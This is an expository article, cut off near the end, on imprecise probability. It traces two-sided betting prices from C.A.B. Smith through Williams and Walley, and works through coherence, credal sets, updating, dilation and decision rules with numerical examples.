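# Upper and Lower Betting Odds: Imprecise Probabilities from C.A.B. Smith to Peter Walley

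## What does it mean to have separate buying and selling prices for a bet?

Imprecise probability is a family of theories in which a person's uncertainty about an event need not be represented by a single number. In the version built on betting, the person names two prices for a bet on the event, the most they would pay for it and the least they would sell it for, and may decline to trade in between. Cedric A.B. Smith, a statistician at the Galton Laboratory in London, proposed this in a 1961 paper, *Consistency in Statistical Inference and Decision*. Peter Williams of the University of Sussex extended the idea in 1975, and Peter Walley developed it into a full theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* largely credits Walley's book for the popularity of the name. All three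 built on a scheme by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which a person had to buy and sell a bet at the same price.

### From odds to a single fair price

A betting rate is the price, between 0 and 1, of a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens, such as rain tomorrow, and 0 if it does not. The payment should be in a unit whose value to the person does not depend on how much they already hold, and small sums of money come close. In the lecture that opens Savage, Bartlett and colleagues' *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the American statistician Leonard Savage recommends thinking of bets that are small but still worth considering, because a sensible person may change their odds when the stakes grow.

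Odds can be converted into betting rates. At odds of 3 to 1 against rain, a backer who stakes 1 wins 3 if it rains and loses the 1 if it stays dry. Buying four tickets at 0.25 each, where each ticket pays 1 if it rains, has the same result, so 3 to 1 against is a betting rate of 0.25. In general, odds of a to b against an event give a rate of b/(a + b). Conversely, a price of p corresponds to odds of (1 − p) to p against. *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* (Nau, 1981) uses this formula to convert prices into odds.

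De Finetti requires the person to name one price for the ticket, then lets an opponent choose whether the person buys or sells at that price, and how many tickets change hands. Nau calls such a person a "fair" bookie, meaning only that they buy and sell at the same rate. The opponent will sell to a person who names too high a price and buy from one who names too low a price, so the person has reason to name the fair price, at which they do not mind which side they get. De Finetti called this price a prevision and used the word for any gamble, meaning any reward whose size depends on which outcome occurs. The ticket is the simplest gamble, and its fair price is what de Finetti meant by the person's probability.

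Why should fair prices behave like probabilities? Under the addition rule, when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of rain and no rain must therefore add up to 1, since one of the two is certain to happen. Someone who prices them at 0.60 and 0.50 breaks this rule, because the prices add up to 1.10.

- The opponent sells them both tickets, for 1.10 in total.
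- Exactly one ticket pays, so they get back 1 and lose 0.10 whatever the weather.

If the prices had been 0.40 and 0.50, the opponent would have bought both tickets for 0.90 and collected 1. The prices must total exactly 1 to prevent the opponent from making a sure profit by either buying or selling both tickets. Nau gives a case with three possible outcomes, two of them priced at 0.6 each. At most one of those two can occur, so a person who has to buy both tickets pays 1.20 for tickets that return at most 1.

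De Finetti published the general result in 1937, and Nau proves it for bets on any finite number of events. Prices avoid sure loss, meaning that no combination of bets guarantees the opponent a win, exactly when they agree with some probability distribution. The laws of probability are therefore theorems about such prices.

The argument depends on the duty to take either side of a bet. The person with prices of 0.40 and 0.50 lost money because the opponent could make them sell at those prices. If these had been only the highest prices they would pay, they would have lost nothing.

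### Two prices and the right to abstain

Smith kept the ticket but no longer required the person to buy or sell it at every price. As Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) describe the scheme in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, the person gives two prices for an event A. The lower probability is the price below which they will bet on A by buying the ticket, and the upper probability is the price above which they will bet against A by selling it. They may abstain at prices between the two. De Finetti's scheme is the special case in which the two prices are equal.

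Suppose a person's lower probability of rain is 0.53 and their upper probability is 0.73. At a price of 0.50 they buy the bet, gaining 0.50 if it rains and losing 0.50 if it does not. At 0.80 they sell it, gaining 0.80 if it stays dry and losing 0.20 if it rains. At 0.60 they do nothing. A follower of de Finetti with a fair price of 0.63 would buy at 0.60 and sell at 0.65, while the first person would not bet at either price. Expressed as odds, the lower and upper probabilities are 53 to 47 on and 73 to 27 on, hence the phrase "upper and lower betting odds".

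Abstaining is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent about a ticket at 0.60 would buy it at 0.59. The person with the gap turns it down at 0.60, at 0.59 and at 0.54, and buys only below 0.53. The buying price should not be higher than the selling price, however. If someone would buy at 0.70 and sell at 0.60, others could get them to do both, and they would lose 0.10 on each pair of trades.

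The upper probability requires no separate judgement once the person has priced a bet on the opposite event. Here A equals 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

1. Selling a rain ticket at price p brings in p and costs A, so the seller's result is p − A.
2. Buying a no-rain ticket at price 1 − p brings in 1 − A and costs 1 − p, so the buyer's result is (1 − A) − (1 − p), which is again p − A.
3. The two trades are the same trade. Willingness to sell rain at every price above 0.73 is therefore willingness to buy no rain at every price below 0.27.

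So the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. The person in the example has a lower probability of 0.27 for no rain and an upper probability of 0.47, which is 1 minus 0.53. Their lower probabilities for rain and no rain, 0.53 and 0.27, add up to 0.80. This falls short of 1 by 0.20, which is also the gap between their lower and upper probabilities for either event.

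The same identity can be derived without considering trades. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, had first listed it as a separate property of upper and lower probabilities, until a colleague, Mario Zanotti, pointed out that it was redundant. It follows from another of the properties. For two events that cannot both happen, the lower probability of one plus the upper probability of the other lies between the lower and upper probabilities that one or the other happens. It is certain that it will either rain or not rain, so both bounds equal 1 and the sum must equal 1 too.

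Smith's lower probability commits a person to buying at prices below it, but not at the exact figure, which also protects them from bets they may lose and cannot win. Under de Finetti's rule, a person whose fair price for rain is 1 can end up paying 1 for a ticket that returns at most 1. Philosophers call this a weak Dutch book. Under Smith's rule, a lower probability of 1 commits the person only to prices below 1, so they still gain if it rains. Wagner (2007), in *The Smith-Walley Interpretation of Subjective Probability*, considers this an advantage of the two-price reading, because a person can give probability 1 to an event that might not happen without exposing themselves to a weak Dutch book.

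### How Smith came to the idea

Doubts about exact probabilities are older than the betting scheme. John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, and that numbers are meaningful only in a special type of case. He illustrated this with a diagram of several paths from impossibility to certainty. Only one path has numbers, and points on different paths often cannot be ranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keynes was writing about a logical relation between propositions rather than anyone's strength of belief, so it is unclear whether he would have welcomed the later theories.

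De Finetti knew of the difficulty too, and responded by idealising. In a 1931 essay that Vicig and Seidenfeld translate in part, he compared probability with experimental science, which replaces the world of sensation with exact quantities. In the same way, he replaced his own vague mood with that of a fictitious agent who grades beliefs without hesitation. He also gave a practical reason for idealising. Suppose the probability that a doctor comes to a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability of a cure if the doctor comes is between 0.25 and 0.40. Multiplying the ends gives a probability between 0.20 and 0.38 that the doctor comes and cures the patient. De Finetti thought this range was little more informative than the vague verbal judgement.

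The mathematician B.O. Koopman introduced numerical upper and lower probabilities in 1940. According to Suppes, Koopman used them only as a technical device for defining ordinary probabilities, and the first real discussions of what they mean came from Smith in 1961 and I.J. Good in 1962. Good, a statistician, held that most subjective probabilities can only be said to lie in some interval of values. He pictured an exact probability function inside a "black box" in the mind, with the person seeing only the rough comparisons that come out. It is debatable whether Good believed this function existed or just found it useful to assume, and he was willing to calculate with exact estimates for simplicity.

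Smith was at first on the other side of the debate over subjective probability. In July 1959 Savage came to a seminar at Birkbeck College in London to argue that statisticians should take the concept seriously. He conceded that it was vague, and said it may be as hard to fix the odds one would offer that a keg of nails meets its specification as to fix the price at which one would sell one's car. He still thought the concept worth using.

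In his reply, Smith considers someone who prefers strawberries and cream to bread and butter, and bread and butter to stale cheese. If they also preferred the cheese to the strawberries, they could never settle on one of the three. Smith said that a few axioms of this kind seem to imply that a consistent person must behave as if they had measurable probabilities and utilities (numerical values for outcomes). He saw "no loophole of escape", though he added "as far as I can see at the moment". Savage and colleagues did not publish the proceedings until 1962, after the paper in which Smith described a loophole had appeared.

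The loophole was in Savage's first axiom, which requires a person to have a preference, or a settled indifference, between every two options. The rule about strawberries and cheese only forbids preferences that go round in a circle. Looking back in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, Smith (1977) singles out Savage's assumption of a complete ordering as the one most people would find too strong, and describes the 1961 theory as what remains when a partial ordering replaces it. The gap between the two prices reflects a missing preference. At 0.60, the person ranks neither buying the ticket nor selling it above doing nothing.

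The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* printed the 1961 paper with a discussion, in which the statistician G.A. Barnard gave the name "Stat Rats" to idealised agents who have exact probabilities for everything and accept every bet that those probabilities favour. De Finetti and Savage soon criticised the paper. But in a footnote to the 1972 edition of his textbook, which Vicig and Seidenfeld quote, Savage called it "tempting" to represent an unsure person by a set of probability measures, and cited Smith among those who had explored the idea.

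### The single number that Smith kept

Smith broke only partly with exact probability. In the summary of the 1961 paper, Smith describes "medial personal probabilities", which obey the classical laws but have no precisely defined values. Each lies within a specified interval. In the rain example, the medial probability of rain might be 0.55, 0.60 or 0.70. If it is 0.60, the medial probability of no rain is 0.40, which lies between 0.27 and 0.47 as required. Nothing in the summary requires the medial value to be the midpoint of the interval.

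Because the intervals contain classical probabilities, classical methods still apply. The summary names Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, as the right method of inference. Suppose the person with the range from 0.53 to 0.73 receives evidence that is 100 times as likely if rain is coming as if it is not. Applying the theorem to each end of the range moves it to roughly 0.991 and 0.996, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.005. This helps to explain why Smith could say the theory leads to generally accepted statistical procedures when samples are large.

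For decisions, Smith retains the rule of maximising expected utility "under very general conditions". At a price of 0.50, every medial value in the range gives the rain ticket a positive expected gain, so the rule leads to buying, as do the two prices. At 0.60, a medial value of 0.55 gives an expected loss of 0.05, while one of 0.70 gives an expected gain of 0.10. The result then depends on which medial value is used, and the two prices do not determine that. A person who is free to abstain need not choose one.

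Smith takes the same moderate position in the 1977 essay, writing that the earlier paper had relaxed Savage's assumptions "without greatly affecting the final results". In the discussion of statistical inference, Smith even fills in missing comparisons to complete a partial ordering, while granting that someone might challenge this step.

Smith had shown both sides of this attitude in 1974, in the printed discussion of the paper by Suppes. He regarded Savage's perfectly consistent decision-maker as an ideal "to be (usually) aimed at", much as physicists define temperature by an ideal heat engine and then measure it with an ordinary thermometer. But he doubted that real people's attitudes fit on a numerical scale at all. He pointed out that hardness is only an ordering, in which diamond scratches glass and glass scratches wood, and he thought probability as an attitude of mind was less well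 defined than hardness.

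## What makes a set of two-sided prices consistent, and what follows from it?

Smith's two prices are for a ticket on a single event. Someone who prices many bets needs to know whether the prices are consistent and what they imply about a bet not yet priced. Williams wrote *Notes on conditional previsions* (2007) as a research report in 1975. Few people saw it before a journal published it 32 years later, but Pelessoni and Vicig (2009), in *Williams Coherence and Beyond*, find early forms of several of the field's fundamental results in it and note its influence on Walley.

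Smith priced tickets, whereas Williams and Walley priced gambles of every kind. They also priced bets that are called off unless some condition holds, and gave rules for deriving new prices from old ones.

Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* explains the theory through the example of Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn without knowing its mix of colours. Two prizes, f1 and f2, depend on the same draw and pay in euros. Jack has already won 50,000 euros, which makes it more reasonable to assume that each further euro is worth the same to him.

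| Prize | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| f2 | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |

The lower prevision of a gamble X, written L(X), is the highest price below which Jack is committed to buying it. The upper prevision, U(X), is the lowest price above which he is committed to selling it. Selling X for 6,000 has the same result as buying −X for −6,000. So U(X) = −L(−X), and rules for buying prices cover selling prices too.

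### Avoiding sure loss

Suppose Jack's buying prices are 5,000 for f1 and 5,500 for f2, or 10,500 for the pair. The pair pays 10,000 if the ball is green or red and 9,000 if it is black, so he loses at least 500 whichever ball he draws. Strictly, he is committed only to prices below the two he named, but even if he pays 100 less for each prize, he loses at least 300.

Prices avoid sure loss when no combination of purchases has this result. For any list of priced gambles X₁, …, Xₙ, in which the same gamble may appear more than once, the condition is:

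max [(X₁ − L(X₁)) + … + (Xₙ − L(Xₙ))] ≥ 0

The maximum is over the possible outcomes (a supremum if there are infinitely many), and each inner bracket is the buyer's gain or loss from one purchase. There must be no fixed amount that the buyer is certain to lose from all the purchases together.

### Coherence

Jack now lowers his buying price for f2 to 4,000 and says he would sell it only for more than 6,000. The table shows his result from each trade at these limits and from one other sale.

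| Trade | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy f1 for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| Buy f2 for 4,000 | −4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sell f2 for 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | −3,000 |
| Sell f2 for 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −4,000 |

None of these trades loses money if the ball is red, so no combination of them loses for certain. But selling f2 for 5,000 leaves Jack with the same amount as buying f1 for 5,000 if the ball is green or red, and with 1,000 more if it is black. Since he is committed to buying f1 at any price below 5,000, he should also be willing to sell f2 at any price above 5,000, so his selling price of 6,000 is too high.

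Walley's coherence condition rules this out. For every list of priced gambles, every priced gamble X₀ and every whole number m from 0 upwards:

max [(X₁ − L(X₁)) + … + (Xₙ − L(Xₙ)) − m(X₀ − L(X₀))] ≥ 0

When m = 0, the condition reduces to avoiding sure loss. If it fails for a larger m, buying X₀ at slightly more than its stated price is better in every outcome than a combination the person already accepts, so the stated price is too low. In Jack's case, X₁ is f1, X₀ is −f2 at a price of −6,000, and m is 1. The bracket is −1,000 on green or red and −2,000 on black.

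Only one gamble in the formula has a minus sign. Pelessoni and Vicig point out that de Finetti's condition allows any number of gambles to have one, because his bettor must sell at the buying price whenever the opponent chooses.

When a person has priced every gamble that they can form by adding and rescaling the others, coherence reduces to three axioms:

1. **Accept sure gains:** L(X) ≥ min X. A gamble that pays at least 2,000 in every outcome has a buying price of at least 2,000.
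2. **Scale with the stake:** L(λX) = λL(X) for every λ above 0. Half of a prize has half the price.
3. **Superadditivity:** L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y). A bundle is worth at least as much as its parts.

De Finetti's fair prices satisfy the third axiom as an equality, but two-sided prices need not, because one gamble in a bundle can offset losses on another. Jack's buying prices for f1 and f2 add up to 9,000, yet they commit him to paying up to 9,500 for the pair. At 9,500 he gains 500 on green or red and loses 500 on black. This outcome is never worse than buying a tenth of f1 for 500, which gains 500 on green, breaks even on red and loses 500 on black.

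These arguments assume that someone who accepts two bets separately will also accept them together, whatever the stakes. That is plausible only if each extra unit of payment is worth as much as the last, and Miranda lists this among the assumptions that may fail in practice.

### Pricing a new gamble

Jack is next offered f3, which pays 2,000 on green, 3,000 on red and 4,000 on black. His existing prices already partly determine what prices he can consistently set for f3.

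- Buying a fifth of f2 for 800 gives him −800, 200 and 1,000 on the three colours. Buying f3 for 2,800 gives −800, 200 and 1,200, which is never worse. He should therefore pay up to 2,800.
- Selling f3 for 3,000 gives 1,000, 0 and −1,000. Buying a fifth of f1 for 1,000 gives exactly the same. He should therefore sell f3 at anything above 3,000.

No other combination of his trades narrows this range. The natural extension of his prices is the rule that produces it. For a new gamble X, E(X) is the highest price μ (strictly, the supremum) for which some combination of existing purchases satisfies, in every outcome:

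X − μ ≥ λ₁(X₁ − L(X₁)) + … + λₙ(Xₙ − L(Xₙ)), with no λ below 0

The natural extension is the least committal price that coherence allows. Jack might have a good reason to pay 2,900 for f3, but nothing he has said commits him to it. Natural extension also corrects incoherent prices, and lowers his selling price for f2 from 6,000 to 5,000. It cannot correct prices that produce a sure loss, because a person who accepts a guaranteed loss of 500 can scale it up without limit, and the formula then gives an infinite buying price for everything.

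Ranges can arise even when all the initial judgements are exact. In *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig consider a tournament between three football teams, with exact probabilities for all 27 combinations of results. Some combinations leave teams level on points, and goals scored then decide the winner, so the 27 probabilities imply only that one team's chance of winning the tournament lies between 0.325 and 0.53. Walley and colleagues trace this kind of problem to George Boole in 1854 and solve it by linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints.

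### The probabilities behind the prices

We can work out the same prices from probabilities. Let g, r and b be the probabilities of green, red and black. The credal set contains every distribution that gives each gamble an expected value (its probability-weighted average payoff) of at least its buying price.

For f1 this means 10,000g + 5,000r ≥ 5,000. Since g + r + b = 1, the right-hand side equals 5,000g + 5,000r + 5,000b, and the condition reduces to g ≥ b. By setting this price for f1, Jack therefore judges green to be at least as probable as black.

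The expected value of f2 is 5,000r + 9,000b, which equals 5,000 − 5,000g + 4,000b. Because g is at least b, the expected value cannot exceed 5,000 − 1,000b. Its highest value is 5,000, when the urn has only red balls. This confirms the selling price found by comparing trades.

The agreement is an instance of the envelope theorem. Buying prices are coherent exactly when there is a set of probability distributions over which each price is the minimum expected value. Selling prices are the maximum expected values over the same set. *Coherent lower previsions* (Miranda, 2012) includes the related result that prices avoid sure loss exactly when the credal set has at least one member. Jack's original price of 5,500 for f2 fails this test, since no distribution with g ≥ b gives f2 an expected value above 5,000.

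His revised buying price of 4,000 for f2 adds the condition 5g − 4b ≤ 1. If the urn holds ten balls, 12 of the 66 possible mixes satisfy both conditions. These include the mix of ten red balls and the mix of five green and five black. The mix of two green and eight red gives f3 its lowest expected value, 2,800.

The credal set can be read as describing a single correct distribution that the person knows only to be somewhere in the set. Smith's medial probabilities fit this reading well. The theorem does not require a correct distribution to exist, however, so the set can also be read as just a summary of the trades someone accepts. Walley took care to distinguish the two readings.

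The urn also shows why the theory uses prices for gambles and not just for events. Suppose Jack reported only the range for each colour that followed from g ≥ b. Green and red could each have any probability from 0 to 1, and black any from 0 to 0.5. A mix of half red and half black fits these ranges, even though it has no green and so violates g ≥ b, and it gives f1 an expected value of 2,500. The ranges alone would therefore commit Jack to paying only 2,500 for f1, half his actual price. This cannot happen with exact probabilities, because the probabilities of events determine every expected value. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, credits Williams with observing in 1976 that different credal sets can share the same upper and lower probabilities.

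### Learning from evidence

A conditional price L(X|B) is the highest price below which a person will buy X in a deal that is void unless B occurs. Under Walley's updating principle, the person should use the same price for X after learning only that B has occurred.

Let B also stand for the number 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. When the lower probability of B is above 0, coherence leaves only one possible value for L(X|B). It is the μ that solves the generalised Bayes rule:

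L(B × (X − μ)) = 0

For a credal set, this amounts to applying Bayes's theorem to every member and taking the lowest resulting expected value. Suppose Jack learns that his ball is not green. Buying f2 for 5,000, in a purchase that is cancelled if the ball is green, gives him 0 on green or red and 4,000 on black. The lowest expected value is 0, in the all-red urn, so his buying price for f2 rises from 4,000 to 5,000. His buying price for f1 falls from 5,000 to 0, because the urn might be half green and half black, and a ball from it that is not green must be black.

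Williams and Walley disagree when there are infinitely many possible conditions. Walley holds that if a person would accept a gamble under each of a set of conditions, one of which must be true, they should accept it outright, even if the set is infinite. Williams requires this only for finite sets. Miranda presents the choice as a trade-off. Prices that meet Williams's rules can always be represented by a credal set and always have a least committal extension, while in infinite problems Walley's may have neither. But Williams's rules can allow an infinite collection of bets that together are certain to lose. The two theories agree for an urn with three colours.

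Learning B also raises its lower probability to 1, although B might not have happened. Since a lower probability of 1 doesn't commit anyone to paying exactly 1, Wagner concludes that people can revise their probabilities by Bayes's theorem without exposing themselves to a weak Dutch book. *Weak Dutch Books with Imprecise Previsions* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2017) sets out the algebra. If a combination of bets can at best break even at the limiting prices, getting each ticket for a small amount ε less improves every outcome by ε times the number of tickets, so the best outcome becomes a gain. The price doesn't show whether the person would pay exactly 1. Recording that requires a list of the gambles the person accepts, and Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, suggests such lists as a possible basis for the whole subject.

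### Ranges that move and ranges that cannot

Suppose someone's range for a hypothesis is 1% to 50%, and they receive evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Every distribution in the credal set agrees on this likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds by 3:

- At 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%.
- At 50%, even odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

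Both ends have risen, but the range has widened. More evidence eventually narrows it. Five independent pieces of this strength multiply the original odds by 243 and give a range from about 71% to 99.6%.

A range from 0 to 1, which theorists call vacuous, stays the same whatever the likelihood ratio. Probabilities of 0 and 1 don't move, and when a value in between moves, another takes its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this problem belief inertia. It can also affect only one end of a range. Evidence might widen a range from 0–50% to 0–75%, for example, but no amount of such evidence will raise the bottom.

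This did not trouble Walley, who called vacuous prices "rather trivial models", suited to complete ignorance and of little practical use, and noted that nearly vacuous ones can still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further, arguing that a vacuous range is never a legitimate state of belief. Either way, someone who wants to learn has to rule out some probabilities beforehand, and which ones they rule out can matter a great deal. After the five pieces of evidence, a lower limit that started at 1% has risen to 71%, but one that started at 0.01% has risen to only 2.4%.

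### Evidence that widens the range whatever it shows

The range widened from 1%–50% to 2.9%–75% because the evidence was three times as likely if the hypothesis were true. Had it been three times as likely if the hypothesis were false, the range would have shrunk to about 0.3%–25%. In some cases, called dilation, a person's range widens whichever result they see.

The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin. A friend picks a claim X. The friend knows whether it is true, but you know nothing about it. The friend writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side, then paints over the markings that tell heads from tails. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 1/2, and your probability range for X is 0 to 1. The coin lands with "X" showing.

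1. The heads side carries the true statement, so the coin has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false.
2. Your probability of heads is therefore now the same as your probability of X, which ranges from 0 to 1.
3. If "not X" had shown, your probability of heads would have been 1 minus your probability of X, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

White objects that the writing on the coin seems irrelevant to how it landed. He also appeals to a principle that people should already hold the opinions they know they will have. You know before the toss that your range for heads will be 0 to 1, so by this principle it should be 0 to 1 already, which is absurd for a fair coin.

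The main reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from James Joyce and others, is that the writing is relevant. Someone who is 90% sure of X should become 90% sure of heads on seeing "X", and 10% sure on seeing "not X". The writing would be irrelevant only to someone whose probability for X was exactly 1/2. Each distribution in your credal set is updated correctly, and their probabilities for heads spread out because they gave X different probabilities from the start. The two results also leave you with different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same. If you then learn that X is true, you will be certain of heads if "X" is showing and certain of tails if "not X" is showing.

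This answers the charge of irrationality fairly well, because it identifies what you have learned and why the range doesn't reflect it, but the practical oddity remains. Before the toss you would have bought a ticket on heads for 0.45. After looking at the coin you are not committed to paying anything for it, whichever side is showing. I.J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, free information has positive expected value for people with exact probabilities. Dilation weakens that guarantee, so a person with two prices can have a reason to refuse free information, although the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that part of the guarantee survives.

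## Does refusing to name one number cost anything?

De Finetti and Savage thought it does. They answered Smith in a joint 1962 paper with an example that Vicig and Seidenfeld reproduce. A seller offers 200 tickets. Half pay 100 each if some event happens, say rain, and are priced at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The other half have the same prices but pay 100 each if it stays dry. A buyer may take any combination.

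Someone with a fair price of 0.63 for rain buys the rain tickets priced up to 63 and the dry tickets priced up to 37. De Finetti and Savage assume that someone with Smith's two prices, 0.53 and 0.73, judges each ticket on its own and so buys only the rain tickets priced up to 53 and the dry tickets priced up to 27.

| Buyer | Tickets | Cost | Result if it rains | Result if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
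| Fair price of 0.63 | 63 rain, 37 dry | 2,719 | 3,581 | 981 |
| Range of 0.53 to 0.73 | 53 rain, 27 dry | 1,809 | 3,491 | 891 |

The buyer with one number ends up 90 better off whatever the weather. The difference comes from the 20 tickets that the other buyer skipped. The ten rain tickets priced from 54 to 63 cost 585, and the ten dry tickets priced from 28 to 37 cost 325, or 910 in total. Either all ten rain tickets or all ten dry tickets will pay 100 each, so the 20 tickets return 1,000. Each rain ticket can be paired with a dry one, 54 with 37, 55 with 36 and so on, so that every pair costs 91 and pays 100.

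Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the mistake is judging tickets one at a time. This is safe with an exact probability, because the expected value of a bundle is the sum of its parts' expected values, but it can fail with a range. The buying prices for one rain ticket and one dry ticket add up to 80, but the two together pay 100 for certain, and coherence requires a person to accept sure gains. So someone who turns the pair down at 91 is breaking Walley's rules. Vicig and Seidenfeld think it uncontroversial that nobody should choose a combination of tickets when another pays more in every outcome, which excludes the 80 tickets and allows the 100.

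The extra 90 didn't come from naming an exact price of 0.63, either. Someone with a fair price of 0.55 would buy 55 rain tickets and 45 dry ones and make 2,925 if it rained, which is 566 less than the buyer with the range. The seller's prices are so low that, as Vicig and Seidenfeld point out, a buyer with no opinion about the weather can make a sure profit of 2,450 by buying the 50 cheapest tickets of each kind.

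When only one ticket is for sale, there is no second ticket to pair it with for a sure gain, so someone who abstains misses only a chance to gamble.

### Choosing among several options

Two prices tell a person when to trade and when they may do nothing. To choose among many combinations of tickets they need a further rule, and theorists disagree about which. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six candidates. The dispute centres on three of them:

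- **Best worst-case expectation**, or Γ-maximin: find each option's lowest expected value over the credal set, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.
- **Maximality:** reject an option only if some one alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- **E-admissibility:** choose only an option that is best, or equal best, under at least one distribution in the set.

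If the set has only one member, all three reduce to maximising expected value. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example in which they lead to different choices. Suppose the probability of rain is between 0.25 and 0.75, and a person can choose one of three things for free: a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, a ticket that pays 1 if it is dry, or 0.40 in cash.

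| Option | Expected value | Worst case | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket | 0.25 to 0.75 | Reject | Allow | Allow |
| Dry ticket | 0.25 to 0.75 | Reject | Allow | Allow |
| Cash | 0.40 | Choose | Allow | Reject |

The cash has the best worst case, since either ticket might be worth only 0.25. Maximality allows the cash because neither ticket beats it at every probability in the range. But at least one ticket is worth 0.50 or more whatever the probability of rain, so the cash is never the best of the three, and E-admissibility rules it out.

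Walley favoured maximality. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who formulated E-admissibility, thinks maximality ignores relevant information. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) considers a person whose probabilities for an event range from 0 to 1. They can bet on it, bet against it or do nothing. If each bet wins 55 or loses 45, then at every probability one of the bets has an expected gain of at least 5, so doing nothing is never best. If each bet wins 45 or loses 55, doing nothing is best at any probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Maximality allows all three options in both cases, while E-admissibility allows doing nothing only in the second.

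Walley answered that people can usually randomise. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the rain ticket and the dry ticket has an expected value of 0.50 under every distribution, so it beats the cash, and maximality then rejects the cash too. Levi replies that most decisions don't allow every such mixture. That may be true in general, but someone choosing between two tickets can toss a coin.

When comparing whole combinations of the 200 tickets, the buyer with the range who follows the worst-case rule buys 53 rain tickets and 47 dry ones, for a profit of 2,741 if it rains and 2,141 if it doesn't. E-admissibility allows any split from 53 rain and 47 dry to 73 rain and 27 dry, and neither rule leads to the 80 tickets.

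### Two bets in a row

This defence depends on seeing all the tickets at once. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, removes that advantage. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely it is that the next object is toothpaste. Elga agrees that a range such as 10% to 80% is a natural answer, but argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact number. Two people with the same evidence might have different exact numbers.

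The argument uses two bets on the weather. The "dry bet" wins $15 if it is dry and loses $10 if it rains. The "rain bet" wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it is dry. A person hears about both in advance, decides whether to take the dry bet, and immediately afterwards decides whether to take the rain bet. Their opinion about rain does not change in between, and they care only about money.

Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not it rains, so refusing both is worse than taking both. Elga concludes that a rational person takes at least one. If the person's probability of rain is p, the expected gain in dollars is 15 − 25p from the dry bet and 25p − 10 from the rain bet. The dry bet is favourable when p is below 0.60 and the rain bet when p is above 0.40, so anyone with an exact probability will want at least one.

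If the range for rain is 0.10 to 0.80, the expected gain runs from −5 to 12.5 for the dry bet and from −7.5 to 10 for the rain bet. Each bet therefore looks optional, and it seems the person may refuse both. This case has the same structure as de Finetti and Savage's example, because each bet amounts to paying $10 for a ticket that pays $25 if it wins, and the two tickets together cost $20 and return $25 whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a very similar case to Hammond in 1988.

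Elga considers four ways to keep the range and still rule out refusing both.

1. **Act on the midpoint.** Someone with a range of 0.10 to 0.80 bets as if the probability were 0.45, and so takes both bets. Elga answers that if no exact probability is justified, it is just as odd to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45.
2. **Narrow the range.** Refusing the dry bet raises the bottom of the range to 0.60, and the rain bet then looks good. Elga objects that opinions should not change without evidence. By this rule, someone who happened to put on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would become confident of rain.
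3. **Make a plan.** Someone who refuses the dry bet plans to take the rain bet, and sticks to the plan.
4. **Judge the sequence.** Each refusal is permissible, but refusing both is not.

The midpoint rule has a worse problem, which Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits to Sarah Moss. People who follow it may not bet like anyone with exact probabilities. In the urn example, when Jack judged only that green was at least as probable as black, the midpoints of his ranges for green, red and black were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. If he buys a ticket on each colour at these prices, he pays 1.25 and gets back 1.

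Elga challenges appeals to plans and sequences with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case, she has just refused the dry bet and is now considering the rain bet. In the other, nobody ever mentioned the dry bet. In both cases she will either win $15 or lose $10 if she accepts the rain bet, and get nothing if she refuses. Elga argues that rationality therefore cannot require her to accept in one case and not in the other, and that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. Resolute choice theorists disagree, on the grounds that people who keep to their plans sometimes do better by their own standards.

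Elga seems right about Sally's second decision. Once she has refused the dry bet, she can no longer get the sure $5 by taking the rain bet. But this makes her first decision more important. Why would she refuse the dry bet when she knows she will be offered the rain bet next?

### Looking ahead

Under the worst-case rule, she wouldn't. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the reasoning:

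- If Sally has taken the dry bet, taking the rain bet as well guarantees her $5, while refusing it leaves her with a worst-case expectation of −5. She will take it.
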